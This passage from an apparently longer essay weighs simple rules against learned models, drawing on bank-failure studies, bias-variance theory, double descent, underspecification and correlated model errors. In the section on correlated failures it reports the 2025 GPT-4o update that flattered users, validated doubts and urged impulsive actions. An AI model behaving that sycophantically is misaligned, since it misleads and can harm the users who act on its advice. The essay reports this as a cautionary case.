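In August 2012, Bank of England officials Haldane and Madouros presented the case for simple rules to regulators at the Federal Reserve's annual meeting in Jackson Hole. In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), they drew on Gigerenzer's research and the idea of overfitting to argue that bank regulation had become too complex to work well.

Haldane and Madouros mainly compared two measures of a bank's capital, the money available to absorb its losses. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio also divides capital by assets, but counts safer assets for less. A bank with $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of mortgages has a leverage ratio of 4%, but if mortgages have a weight of 50%, its risk-weighted ratio is 8%. International rules agreed in 2004 let banks set many of the weights with their own models. By Haldane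 and Madouros's rough estimate, a large bank's models could need several million parameters, often estimated from no more than 20 or 30 years of data.

In a study of about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 failed or needed government rescue during the financial crisis. The leverage ratios of these 37 banks had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than those of the survivors, a statistically significant difference. Their risk-weighted capital ratios had not been significantly different.

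*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) extended this to 116 banks, 42 of which failed, in 25 countries. It compared 11 indicators, using for each the cut-off that best separated the failures from the survivors. A leverage ratio below about 4.15% picked out 74% of the banks that failed and wrongly flagged 35% of those that survived, a difference of about 39 percentage points. The difference was about 20 points for the risk-weighted ratio and only 14 for the net stable funding ratio, a complicated measure of how reliable a bank's funding is. Simplicity alone did not make an indicator good, because the difference was also 14 points for the share of assets that are liquid, which is as simple as the leverage ratio.

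A more serious limitation is that these results do not test the million-parameter models that Haldane and Madouros were criticising. As Aikman and colleagues acknowledge, banks in 2006 were still reporting under the first Basel agreement, which had only a handful of fixed risk weights. The crisis data therefore compare a ratio with no weights to a ratio with a few.

The ranking also changes with the kind of bank and the forecast horizon. Among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed, Haldane and Madouros found that the risk-weighted ratio significantly predicted failure but the leverage ratio did not. Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones. For 1988 to 1993, *Capital ratios as predictors of bank failure* reports that simple ratios did as well as the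 risk-weighted ratio over a year or two but were less accurate over longer horizons.

### Varying the amount of data

Haldane and Madouros used the small American banks for a cleaner test of the variance explanation. They fitted a model with five indicators, covering capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity, to random samples of different sizes, and used it to predict failures among the other banks. With samples of 100, the model did worse than each of its five indicators alone, and worse than giving every bank the same probability of failure. With samples of 1,000, it beat the uniform probability but did not beat the liquidity indicator alone.

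Sample size is a little misleading here, because the number of failures matters more when failures are rare. Only about 5% of these banks failed, so a sample of 100 contained about five failures from which to estimate five weights.

A second experiment used artificial share prices whose volatility followed a known formula. With less than about two years of daily prices, a simpler formula predicted volatility better than the true one, which had more parameters to estimate. The true formula needed more than 100,000 days of prices, or about 400 years, to predict better than the simpler one. The result depends on the simulated process, but it shows that a model with the correct form can still be a worse choice than a simpler one when data are limited.

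Aikman and colleagues also compared a regression with a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, each of which can settle the case. Their tree flags a bank at once if its leverage ratio is below 4.1%. If not, it flags the bank if the market value of its shares is below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets. It clears a bank that passes both tests if the bank has little wholesale funding, meaning money from other financial institutions and markets, or if its loans are less than 1.4 times its deposits. The tree flags the Swiss bank UBS at the first question because its leverage ratio was 1.7%. But it clears Wachovia, an American bank brought down partly by subprime mortgages, which none of the questions cover.

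They then fitted trees and logistic regressions to a random 70% of the banks and tested them on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times. The regression did better than the fitted trees with all four indicators, but worse without wholesale funding. The tree they had ordered by judgement did slightly better than the fitted trees in both cases. A regression with four inputs is not very flexible, so this comparison is weak evidence about modern machine learning.

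### Rare bursts of losses

Whether a simple rule predicts better depends on how the risk is distributed as well as on sample size. Aikman and colleagues simulated a bank's corporate loans by reshuffling ten-year blocks of real default rates from 1920 to 2011. They compared a flat rule, which requires capital equal to 8% of every loan, with a model-based rule, which estimates the chance of default from the previous five years of data. The model-based rule is meant to leave the bank short of capital in only one year in a thousand.

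For a typical portfolio, losses exceeded the model-based capital about once in a hundred years, ten times as often as intended, but never exceeded the capital required by the flat rule. The flat rule had the advantage of requiring 50% more capital. However, Aikman and colleagues found that a slightly finer simple rule, with five fixed charges based on credit ratings, still did better than the model when scaled to require the same average capital.

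The model failed because defaults come in bursts. After five quiet years, the estimated risk is low, so the bank holds too little capital to cover the next burst. Such a distribution is fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. In another simulation that held the mean and variance constant, the model-based approach tended to do worse as the tails got fatter. On the original portfolio, the model-based approach needed about 20 years of data to meet its target.

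The result reversed for the riskiest loans, those rated CCC to C. Losses on them exceeded the flat 8% charge in 30% of years and the model-based capital in 6%, though the model required two to three times as much capital. These loans default so often that 8% is too low. The flat charge has no variance, but here its bias led to far more shortfalls than the model's instability did.

Aikman and colleagues combined the two approaches by stopping the model's estimated default rate from falling below half its historical average. With that floor, losses never exceeded capital on loans rated AA to B, and the bank generally needed less capital than under the simple rules. An overseer could similarly let a learned model make ordinary adjustments but set a fixed limit to keep it from underestimating risk after a quiet period.

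### Once banks are held to the rule

The two economists invited to comment on the Jackson Hole paper, *The Dog and the Frisbee*, liked its spirit but doubted that its results would hold once regulators applied them. De Gregorio (2012) thought the leverage ratio had predicted bank failure well mainly because most regulators were not yet limiting it. When a ratio has a legal minimum, banks adjust to stay above it, and the differences between them become less informative. They had done this with the risk-weighted ratio by moving into mortgages, which had low risk weights. He argued that if regulators had limited leverage instead, the risk-weighted ratio would have been the better predictor.

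Prasad (2012), in a second commentary on the paper, objected that a rule that fits the last crisis may not fit the next, and that the paper's comparisons ignored how markets would have adapted to a simpler rule. His example was China in 2007, when the central bank gave commercial banks two plain instructions, not to lend too much and not to let many new bad loans appear. The banks had lent heavily to state enterprises, and the weaker enterprises would default if the lending stopped. The banks followed both instructions by continuing to lend to state enterprises and cutting back on loans to private firms, so credit went to the wrong borrowers.

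Haldane and Madouros had raised the same problem as Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They noted that American banks were already subject to a leverage limit, which might be why the leverage ratio did badly among the 8,500 banks. Their other explanation was that risk weights work better for simple banks.

Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) tried to check this with 76 large banks. The risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor in North America, where regulators had limited leverage before the crisis, while the leverage ratio was better in the rest of the world. De Gregorio's argument implies this pattern, although Buckmann and colleagues caution that the regions may have differed in other ways. Their study also covers the same crisis as the other bank studies, and one of its researchers, Sujit Kapadia, also worked on the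 study by Aikman and colleagues, so the bank studies should not count as several independent confirmations.

In the floor debate recorded in the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2012), Erkki Liikanen asked whether simple limits should replace risk weights or be added to them, since adding them would not simplify anything. The evidence from Buckmann and colleagues favours adding them. They flagged a bank if it fell below any one of three thresholds, for leverage, risk-weighted capital and stable funding. When the aim was to catch more than 80% of failures, this gave fewer false alarms than any single measure. It also allowed looser thresholds. To catch 85% of failures, the leverage threshold could be 4.15% instead of 5%. International rules now use several such measures together. Three thresholds are still easy to read, and a bank that games one may still fall below another.

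Others at the meeting questioned Haldane's wish to pair simpler rules with more discretion for supervisors. Adam Posen said that the purpose of simple rules is to constrain supervisors. Patrick Honohan said that discretion amounts to a very complex set of unwritten rules, with the advantage that nobody can game them. Most bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, so an overseer who gives people more discretion should probably check how they use it.

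Gaming violates premise 5, that the data do not depend on the system, and is not a problem of bias or variance. A readable rule may be easier to game than a learned model, since everyone knows where the threshold is. Aikman and colleagues reply that people will also game complex rules, and that this gaming is harder to notice.

### How far the old results carry today

The flexible methods that lost to take-the-best date from the mid-1990s or earlier, and the random forest in the bail study is also an old method. None of these comparisons includes boosted trees like those in eCARTv5, or the newer models that developers pretrain on many other data tables before applying them to a small one. The results are therefore not a reliable forecast of how a checklist would do against current software.

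Pretraining could weaken a simple rule's main advantage, its low variance on small samples. A model that has already learned what patterns tables usually contain should need fewer new cases to settle on one, which should lower its variance. This assumes that the new table resembles those used in pretraining. Having only a few hundred cases is therefore a weaker reason to use a checklist than it was in 2009, and an overseer who relies on that reason should first test a pretrained model on held-out cases.

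In the more recent Yale New Haven comparison, eCARTv5 did better than NEWS, while the Epic index did worse than NEWS. A large training set can keep variance low, but it does not guarantee a good model.

A simple rule tends to predict better when there are few examples of the outcome for each input, when the outcome is hard to predict anyway, when losses come in rare bursts that recent data may miss, or when a couple of inputs carry nearly all the information. A learned model has the advantage when there are many examples, when many inputs matter in combination, or when a fixed rule would be badly wrong for some group of cases, as the flat charge was for the riskiest loans. If the people being scored can change their behaviour to suit the score, past accuracy is weak evidence that either will predict well in future.

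A small hospital can fail the first of these tests and still do well with a learned model. About 4.6% of stays in the Yale New Haven study involved a deterioration. At that rate, 1,000 local stays would include about 46 deteriorations, far too few to fit a model with eCARTv5's 97 inputs from scratch. The hospital can instead use the version already fitted to admissions elsewhere. This removes most of the variance, but the model's accuracy then depends on how closely those patients resemble the hospital's own.

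## Whether flexible models vary more, and how they err on unfamiliar data

A hospital that adopts a large model fitted elsewhere needs to know whether the model's size makes it unstable, and how it will perform on patients unlike those in its training data. The decomposition does not imply Premise 2, that more flexibility brings more variance. Recht (2025), in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, points out that nothing in the algebra makes variance grow when bias shrinks. Both can even be zero. If every patient stayed exactly one day for each decade of age, a line through any two patients of different ages would correctly forecast every patient's stay.

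Textbooks often advise using fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than training cases. Recht calls advice of this kind "downright harmful". He would find several models that fit the training data well and choose the one with the lowest error on a test set. That is a reasonable way to pick a model, but an overseer can't learn from it how much the model would change after another round of training.

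### Double descent

The old worry about large models is justified at one point, where a model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. Suppose a model with one weight is trained on one patient, whose input is 0.1 and who by chance stayed two days longer than average. The input has no bearing on length of stay, but matching the two extra days exactly takes a weight of 20, so the forecast for a new patient with an input of 1 is 20 days too long.

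If we add a second useless input, on which the past patient has a value of 1, many pairs of weights fit the data exactly, including 20 and 0. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.2 and 2, and it gives a new patient with a value of 1 on both inputs a forecast only 2.2 days too long. The extra weight reduces the error because the fit no longer depends on an input that was close to zero.

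The same thing happens in a linear regression with n cases, d weights and independent, standard normal inputs. Where many sets of weights fit exactly, suppose the statistician takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent, the usual method of training in small steps, reaches this solution if it starts from zero. With noise of σ², the variance that comes from noise in the training outcomes is

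σ² · d / (n − d − 1) when d is less than n − 1

σ² · n / (d − n − 1) when d is more than n + 1

With 100 cases and noise of 4, this gives:

| Weights | Variance from noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 4.1 |
| 90 | 40 |
| 98 | 392 |
| 102 | 400 |
| 110 | 44 |
| 200 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 |

A regression with 1,000 weights has about the same variance from this source as one with 10. But the larger regression recovers, on average, only a tenth of each true weight, so its bias is large if all 1,000 inputs matter equally. It does better when a few combinations of inputs carry most of the information. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) explains that the smallest-weights solution relies mainly on the most informative combinations.

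When variance peaks like this and bias keeps falling, total error can fall, rise to a peak near the point where the model first fits the training data exactly, and then fall again. Belkin and colleagues popularized this pattern as "double descent" in 2019, though Wilson traces it to papers by physicists and computer scientists from 1989 onwards.

### Measuring variance in neural networks

Geman and colleagues had seen variance dip in their largest networks and attributed this to problems with training. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) re-examined the question in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, using networks with up to thousands of hidden units. At each width (the number of units in the hidden layer), they drew 50 bootstrap samples of handwritten digits and trained a network on each. Bias and variance both fell as the networks got wider, even with only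 100 training images. They also fitted 100 networks to noisy points from a sine wave, and the fitted curves became more alike as the width rose from 15 units to 10,000.

For the small-sample result, Neal and colleagues tuned the size of the training steps separately for each width. When they used one step size for all widths, bias no longer fell steadily.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, used a method that needs less computation and applied it to larger networks. They split 50,000 training photographs into two halves, trained a network on each half, and compared the two networks' predictions for the same test photograph. Half the squared difference between the two predictions is an unbiased estimate of the variance. For example, if two models forecast stays of 4 and 6 days, the estimate is 2. They did this for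 three random splits, which gave six networks at each network width. They then subtracted the variance from the total error, which left bias and noise combined.

As the networks widened, variance rose and then fell, while bias fell throughout. Bias was so much larger than variance that total error fell without a peak. Yang and colleagues produced a peak in total error, known as double descent, by replacing some of the training labels with random ones, which raised the variance. They also found that adding layers lowered bias and raised variance slightly. Enlarging a network can therefore raise or lower its variance, depending on whether the developer deepens or widens it.

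The method gives the variance of a model trained on half the data, which will usually differ from that of the finished model. Still, a developer who can train a model twice can give an overseer a rough estimate of the finished model's variance.

### Which sources of randomness matter

Networks usually start training from random weights, so two networks trained on the same data can differ. Neal and colleagues separated variance due to the training sample from variance due to the training process. They found that as networks got wider, variance due to the process shrank, while variance due to the sample rose slowly and levelled off. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show that this split depends on an arbitrary choice, because some of the variance comes from the data and the starting weights jointly.

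Suppose the bed forecast's variance of 6 consists of 1 from the data alone, 1 from the starting weights alone, and 4 from particular combinations of the two. Neal and colleagues' method would attribute 1 to the data and 5 to training, and reversing the order of the calculation would swap those numbers. Adlam and Pennington instead report the joint part, here 4, separately. They calculated each part for a simplified network whose first layer stays random, and found that the joint part alone causes the peak. The peak occurs even without noise in the labels, though noise makes it higher.

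Averaging networks trained from different starting points divides both the starting-weight part and the joint part of the variance by the number of networks. With five networks trained on the same 1,000 cases, the variance in the example falls from 6 to 0.2 + 1 + 0.8 = 2. If each of the five networks also had its own data set, the variance would fall to 1.2. In Adlam and Pennington's model, averaging over new starting points helps more in narrow networks, and averaging over new data sets helps more in wide ones, where little of the variance comes from the starting weights.

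### Why size is a poor guide

Neal concluded in 2019 that textbooks should stop presenting the bias-variance trade-off as always true. Wilson thinks older theory had already explained how large models can predict well. In his view, how well a model predicts depends on which of the possible fits the training method favours. He fitted polynomials to data from three functions. At every sample size, a 15th-degree polynomial with a penalty that grew with the degree of each term predicted at least as well as both a 2nd-degree polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-degree one. The penalty kept the curve simple when there were few data points and allowed it to bend when there were many.

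One of the older results he cites limits a model's error by how far someone can compress it. Let C be the size of the compressed model in bits, and let the error on each case lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ training error + √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The bound does not include the number of parameters. For a model that compresses to 10,000 bits, with δ at 0.05 and 900,000 training cases (about as many admissions as eCARTv5 had), expected error is at most about 6 percentage points above training error. With 1,000 cases, the limit exceeds 100%, so it is useless. Wilson reports that a bound of this type puts the error of an image classifier with millions of parameters below 16.6%, and that larger networks often compress better after training than smaller ones. However, the bound covers total error, so an overseer can't get the variance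 from it, and it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data.

Double descent may seldom matter in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language and image models improve with size. A likely reason is that developers use regularisation, which discourages complicated fits, or stop training early. Jeffares and van der Schaar also doubt that parameter count is a good measure of complexity in models like these.

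Larger models can still do worse when data are scarce. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, trained four kinds of network, varying the model size, the number of distinct examples and the length of training separately. With the data fixed, the best result they could reach got worse beyond a certain model size, about 250,000 parameters for 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They proposed a formula with a term for overfitting that grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of data. It predicted the results of larger runs better than existing formulas in 16 of 18 comparisons. They saw no second descent, perhaps because they recorded the best score during each run and tried only widely spaced sizes.

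This seems to conflict with Neal and colleagues' finding that wider networks did better on the same kind of digits. The loss function may explain part of the difference. Bryant and Liu scored the digit networks with cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, while Neal and colleagues measured squared error. When Yang and colleagues switched to cross-entropy, their total error also rose with width before falling again.

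An overseer therefore can't infer a model's variance from its size or, as the two versions of take-the-best showed, a rule's variance from its length. A large model may be more stable than a medium-sized one, but this can depend on the network's depth, the quality of the labels and the training method. The evidence better supports the half of premise 2 about bias, since bias fell with width in nearly all of these measurements, but the test data in them closely resembled the training data.

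### What changes on unfamiliar data

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it is used on. It can have an outside cause, such as a hospital buying a new scanner, or the system's own effects can cause it. Yang and colleagues studied the first kind by testing their networks on photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur. Both bias and variance rose, but most of the extra error was bias. Their bias figure includes noise, so some of the increase may be error that no predictor could avoid because the damage had destroyed detail in the photographs.

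Checking whether models agree can fail to reveal that their forecasts have become less accurate. Suppose a new discharge policy keeps every patient in hospital for two more days, and the learned model's forecasts were already half a day too short on average. Its bias rises from 0.5 to 2.5 days and its expected squared error from 10.25 to 16.25. Its variance is still 6, so versions trained on different samples of the old data disagree no more than before. Rerunning the model also gives the same forecast. Staff would discover the problem only by comparing forecasts with actual stays.

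### Models that tie in testing and differ in use

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes underspecification, another kind of failure that retraining can expose. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but work in different ways. Those differences can matter when the data change.

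To look for it, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on a much bigger collection of images, but varied only the final stage of its training. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation across copies.

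| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |

The spread among the ResNet-50 copies was more than 20 times as large on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones. But even a copy two standard deviations above average would have scored only about 25% on the pixelated photographs. All 50 copies shared nearly all of the 56-point drop, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding about bias.

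Two ResNet-50 copies also gave different answers for 51% of photographs showing objects in unusual settings, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. A hospital could run several copies of a model and treat a rise in disagreement as a warning, though this would miss any error that the copies share.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in medical systems. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions performed similarly on photographs from the four types of camera in the training data, but differed more on those from a fifth. For two versions, the match between predicted risk and actual disease was nearly identical on the familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one.

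Another experiment used a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, with records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the injury from blood tests. Routine tests usually happen in the morning, while patients the staff are worried about get extra tests at other times, so the time of a test is correlated with risk for reasons that have little to do with the kidneys. When D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times and removed tests irrelevant to the diagnosis, the 15 versions of the model they had trained got worse by different amounts. Two versions that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients.

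A stress test of this kind describes one trained model, so an overseer who approves a model should ask for the tests again whenever the developer retrains it, even if the design, data and ordinary test score are unchanged. Averaging is less dependable here than it was for reducing variance on familiar data. D'Amour and colleagues warn that an average may do worse than one carefully chosen version if it includes versions that perform badly under the new conditions.

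### Whether a fixed rule holds up better

A model with few parameters can still be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and only this rate can be estimated from the case counts. Growth is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, but also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Yet the model predicts that about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. More data from the early weeks would not settle which is right, but knowing how long patients stay infectious would.

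They also built 1,000 linear scores that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Each score used a different selection of genetic variants that are nearly interchangeable because they tend to occur together. The scores did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, but their performance varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. The correlation between the scores' ranks in the two groups was only 0.135. A person could understand how a linear score like this is calculated and still not know whether it would work for a new population.

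Even the simple models were fitted to data. A rule that experts write down and never refit has no random seed, and every hospital that adopts it uses the same rule. That removes the spread between copies but not the shared error, which was the larger part of the loss in the image experiments. Neither Yang and colleagues nor D'Amour and colleagues tested a handwritten rule, so their results don't show whether its shared error would grow more or less than a learned model's.

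When conditions change, either the rule or the learned model could have the lower expected error. In the bed forecast, the rule is off by three days on average and the model by half a day. If both forecasts were too short, the policy that adds two days to every stay raises the rule's expected error to 29.5 and the model's to 16.25. If both were too long, the same policy happens to correct most of the rule's bias, so the rule's expected error falls to 5.5 while the model's rises to 12.25. The conflicting results for the Epic index and NEWS suggest that rankings change from one hospital to another, although those studies may also have differed in method.

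A readable rule has a clearer advantage before anything changes, because staff can list its inputs and work out which changes could affect it. Moving a hospital's routine blood tests from morning to evening might make the kidney model less accurate, but it won't affect NEWS2, which uses no blood tests. Developers can give a learned model some of the same protection. When D'Amour and colleagues trained a version of the kidney model without the time of day, it did just as well on the ordinary test. An overseer can ask developers to try leaving out any input that reflects a hospital's routine more than the patient's condition, and to justify keeping that input if the model is just as accurate without it.

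## Average error and serious harm

The comparisons so far have mostly ranked systems by average error, which premise 1 assumes an overseer wants to reduce. But two systems can have the same average error even though one is much more dangerous. Suppose system A's forecasts are always off by 1 day, while system B's are off by 10 days in 1% of cases and otherwise exact. Both have a mean squared error of 1, because 1% of 10² is 1. If only errors of 5 days or more cause harm, A harms no one, while B harms one patient in a hundred.

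Splitting the error into bias and variance doesn't necessarily reveal the risk of large errors. Suppose B's large errors occur at random from one training sample to the next, and are overestimates as often as underestimates. B then has no bias and a variance of 1. A third system, with normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, has the same bias and variance, but fewer than one in a million of its forecasts are off by more than 5 days.

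Which method is safer can also depend on how large an error must be to cause harm. Take the bed forecast with 1,000 training cases, and assume that all the scatter is normally distributed, including the noise in patients' stays. The learned model is more accurate on average. If harm begins at errors of more than 5 days, the model is also safer, because it is off by that much for 12% of patients and the simple rule for 17%. If harm begins at errors of more than 10 days, the rule is safer, because it is off by that much for about 5 patients in 10,000 and the model for about 18.

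### When the usual answer is wrong

Many decisions are simply right or wrong, such as whether to call the critical care team. Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, extended the decomposition to these by charging 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. He starts from the main prediction, which for this loss is the most common answer among models fitted to different training samples. Bias is 0 if the main prediction is the best possible answer and 1 if it isn't. Variance is the share of models that depart from the main prediction. With two possible answers and no noise,

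error = variance, if the main prediction is right

error = 1 − variance, if the main prediction is wrong

When there are only two possible answers, variance adds to error if the model's usual answer is right and reduces error if the usual answer is wrong, because any other answer must then be right.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of one model. A model that is right in 60% of runs on some case has a variance of 0.4 and an error of 0.4. One that is right in 40% of runs also has a variance of 0.4, but its error is 0.6. Taking a majority vote over independent runs removes the variance, with opposite effects:

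| Runs in the vote | Vote is right, model right 60% of the time | Vote is right, model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% |

The runs disagree equally often in both cases, so measuring disagreement can't show whether a vote will help or hurt. Reducing a system's variance before checking its bias can therefore do harm. With a vote, a deteriorating patient whom 40% of runs would have flagged is missed every time. Average accuracy may not reveal this harm either. If a ward has equal numbers of both kinds of case, accuracy is 50% before and after the vote, but the errors now always fall on the same patients.

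Something like this happened in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), which had two small language models vote over 64 answers to each of 198 hard science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other, while average accuracy rose slightly for both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win the vote even if the model is usually wrong, as long as its wrong answers are scattered. That is less likely for models in a reasoning mode, whose wrong answers coincide more often, according to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026).

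Domingos concluded that variance does less harm in right-or-wrong decisions than squared error would suggest. He fitted decision trees to 100 bootstrap samples from each of 30 data sets and varied how deep the trees could grow. Variance rose with depth on most of the data sets, but some of it helped because it fell on cases where the main prediction was wrong. Trees of unlimited depth did best on 14 data sets and trees with a single question on 6. The other 10 had the classical pattern, in which error was lowest at an intermediate depth. He assumed there was no noise because noise is hard to estimate.

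### How much worse a large error is

*Loss Functions Modulate the Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-off* (Bear and Cushman, 2020) uses a game called Bias-Variance Darts to show that which player does better can depend on how the board is scored. Lefty's darts always land in a small area a few inches left of centre, while Loosey's scatter widely around the centre. On a board with large scoring regions, Lefty wins by 400 points to 250 because near misses still count. If only the middle scores, Loosey wins by 50 points to 0.

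They assumed normally distributed errors and varied how fast the harm grows with the size of the error. The table applies their method to two forecasters with the same mean squared error. One is always off by 2 days in the same direction, and the other has no bias but a standard deviation of 2 days.

| Cost of an error | Always 2 days out | No bias, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of its size | 1.41 | 1.16 |
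| Its size | 2 | 1.60 |
| Its square | 4 | 4 |
| Its cube | 8 | 12.8 |
| Its fourth power | 16 | 48 |

The overseer should be indifferent only in the squared-error row. If harm grows faster than the square of the error, the steadier forecaster is better, which gives some support to people who prefer a simple rule when lives are at stake. Bear and Cushman suggest that people may lean towards biased but steady strategies when they face a risk of death or extreme harm.

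However, a steady rule is safe only while its bias stays in the harmless range. If harm begins at an error of 5 days, a rule that is always off by 6 does harm every time. The flat capital charge on the riskiest loans failed in a similar way. Real errors may also have fatter tails than a normal distribution, and if so, the table understates the harm from scatter.

### Misses, false alarms and harm that nobody can undo

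The direction of an error matters too. In the Yale New Haven comparison, eCARTv5 raised about 630 fewer false alarms than NEWS for each extra deterioration it missed. Most hospitals would presumably accept that exchange, but an overseer who thought one missed deterioration worse than 630 false alarms should have preferred NEWS at those thresholds. No measure of average accuracy can determine which preference is right.

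Domingos's decomposition allows some errors to count more than others, which changes the answer a steadied system would give. The main prediction is the answer with the lowest average loss when each model's answer is treated in turn as the truth. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the main prediction is "alarm" whenever more than one model in eleven raises one. The deteriorating patient whom 40% of models flag would then get an alarm every time, whereas a plain majority vote would always miss her. But a healthy patient whom 40% of models flag would also get an alarm every time. The hospital can't tell whether the change is worthwhile without knowing how many such patients deteriorate, so it again needs the right answers.

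Averaging also assumes that good cases can make up for bad ones. If B makes one forecast a day, it has a 63% chance of at least one ten-day error within 100 days. A hospital can recover from planning one bed badly, but if the first large error kills someone or ruins a firm, accurate forecasts on other days don't repair the harm. Bear and Cushman mention an investor whose losses hurt more and more until he goes broke, after which further losses hardly matter to him. A cost curve that flattens at that point treats losing everything as only slightly worse than losing nearly everything, even though losing everything leaves him unable to try again.

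### Failures that strike together

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious fault in their warning system on any given day. Whether they use separate systems or share one model, the average error for each hospital is the same, and an average of ten hospitals a day have a fault. If the systems are separate and fail independently, the number rarely goes above 20. If the hospitals share one model that fails everywhere at once, no hospital has a fault on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day all 1,000 do and none can help its neighbours.

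Insurers care about the difference between one large loss and many related ones. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could bear a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* that similar models could lead many firms into the same exposures, and that a few dominant providers could become single points of failure. They wrote the report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system.

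OpenAI had a failure of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the offline tests had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update. It began a full rollback three days after completing the release. The rollback took about a day and could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

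Using several different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is.

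Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent.

Diversity can still reduce failures when programs tend to fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran 48 AI-written programs for the same missile-defence task on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. They traced many of these shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though it would have fallen below one if failures were independent.

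A simple rule can cause correlated failures too. If NEWS2 scores one kind of patient inaccurately, it does so in every hospital that uses it. But staff can look for such patients in advance, and the rule's behaviour can't change overnight with an update that few people have examined.

### Putting a price on harm

A statistician could reply that these examples only show squared error to be the wrong loss function. The overseer should choose one that prices harm properly and then decompose that. For a large class of losses, called Bregman divergences, this works. Take any smooth, strictly convex function F, meaning one that curves upwards throughout. The loss for predicting y when the outcome is t is the gap between F at t and the straight line that touches F at y:

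D(t, y) = F(t) − F(y) − F′(y)(t − y)

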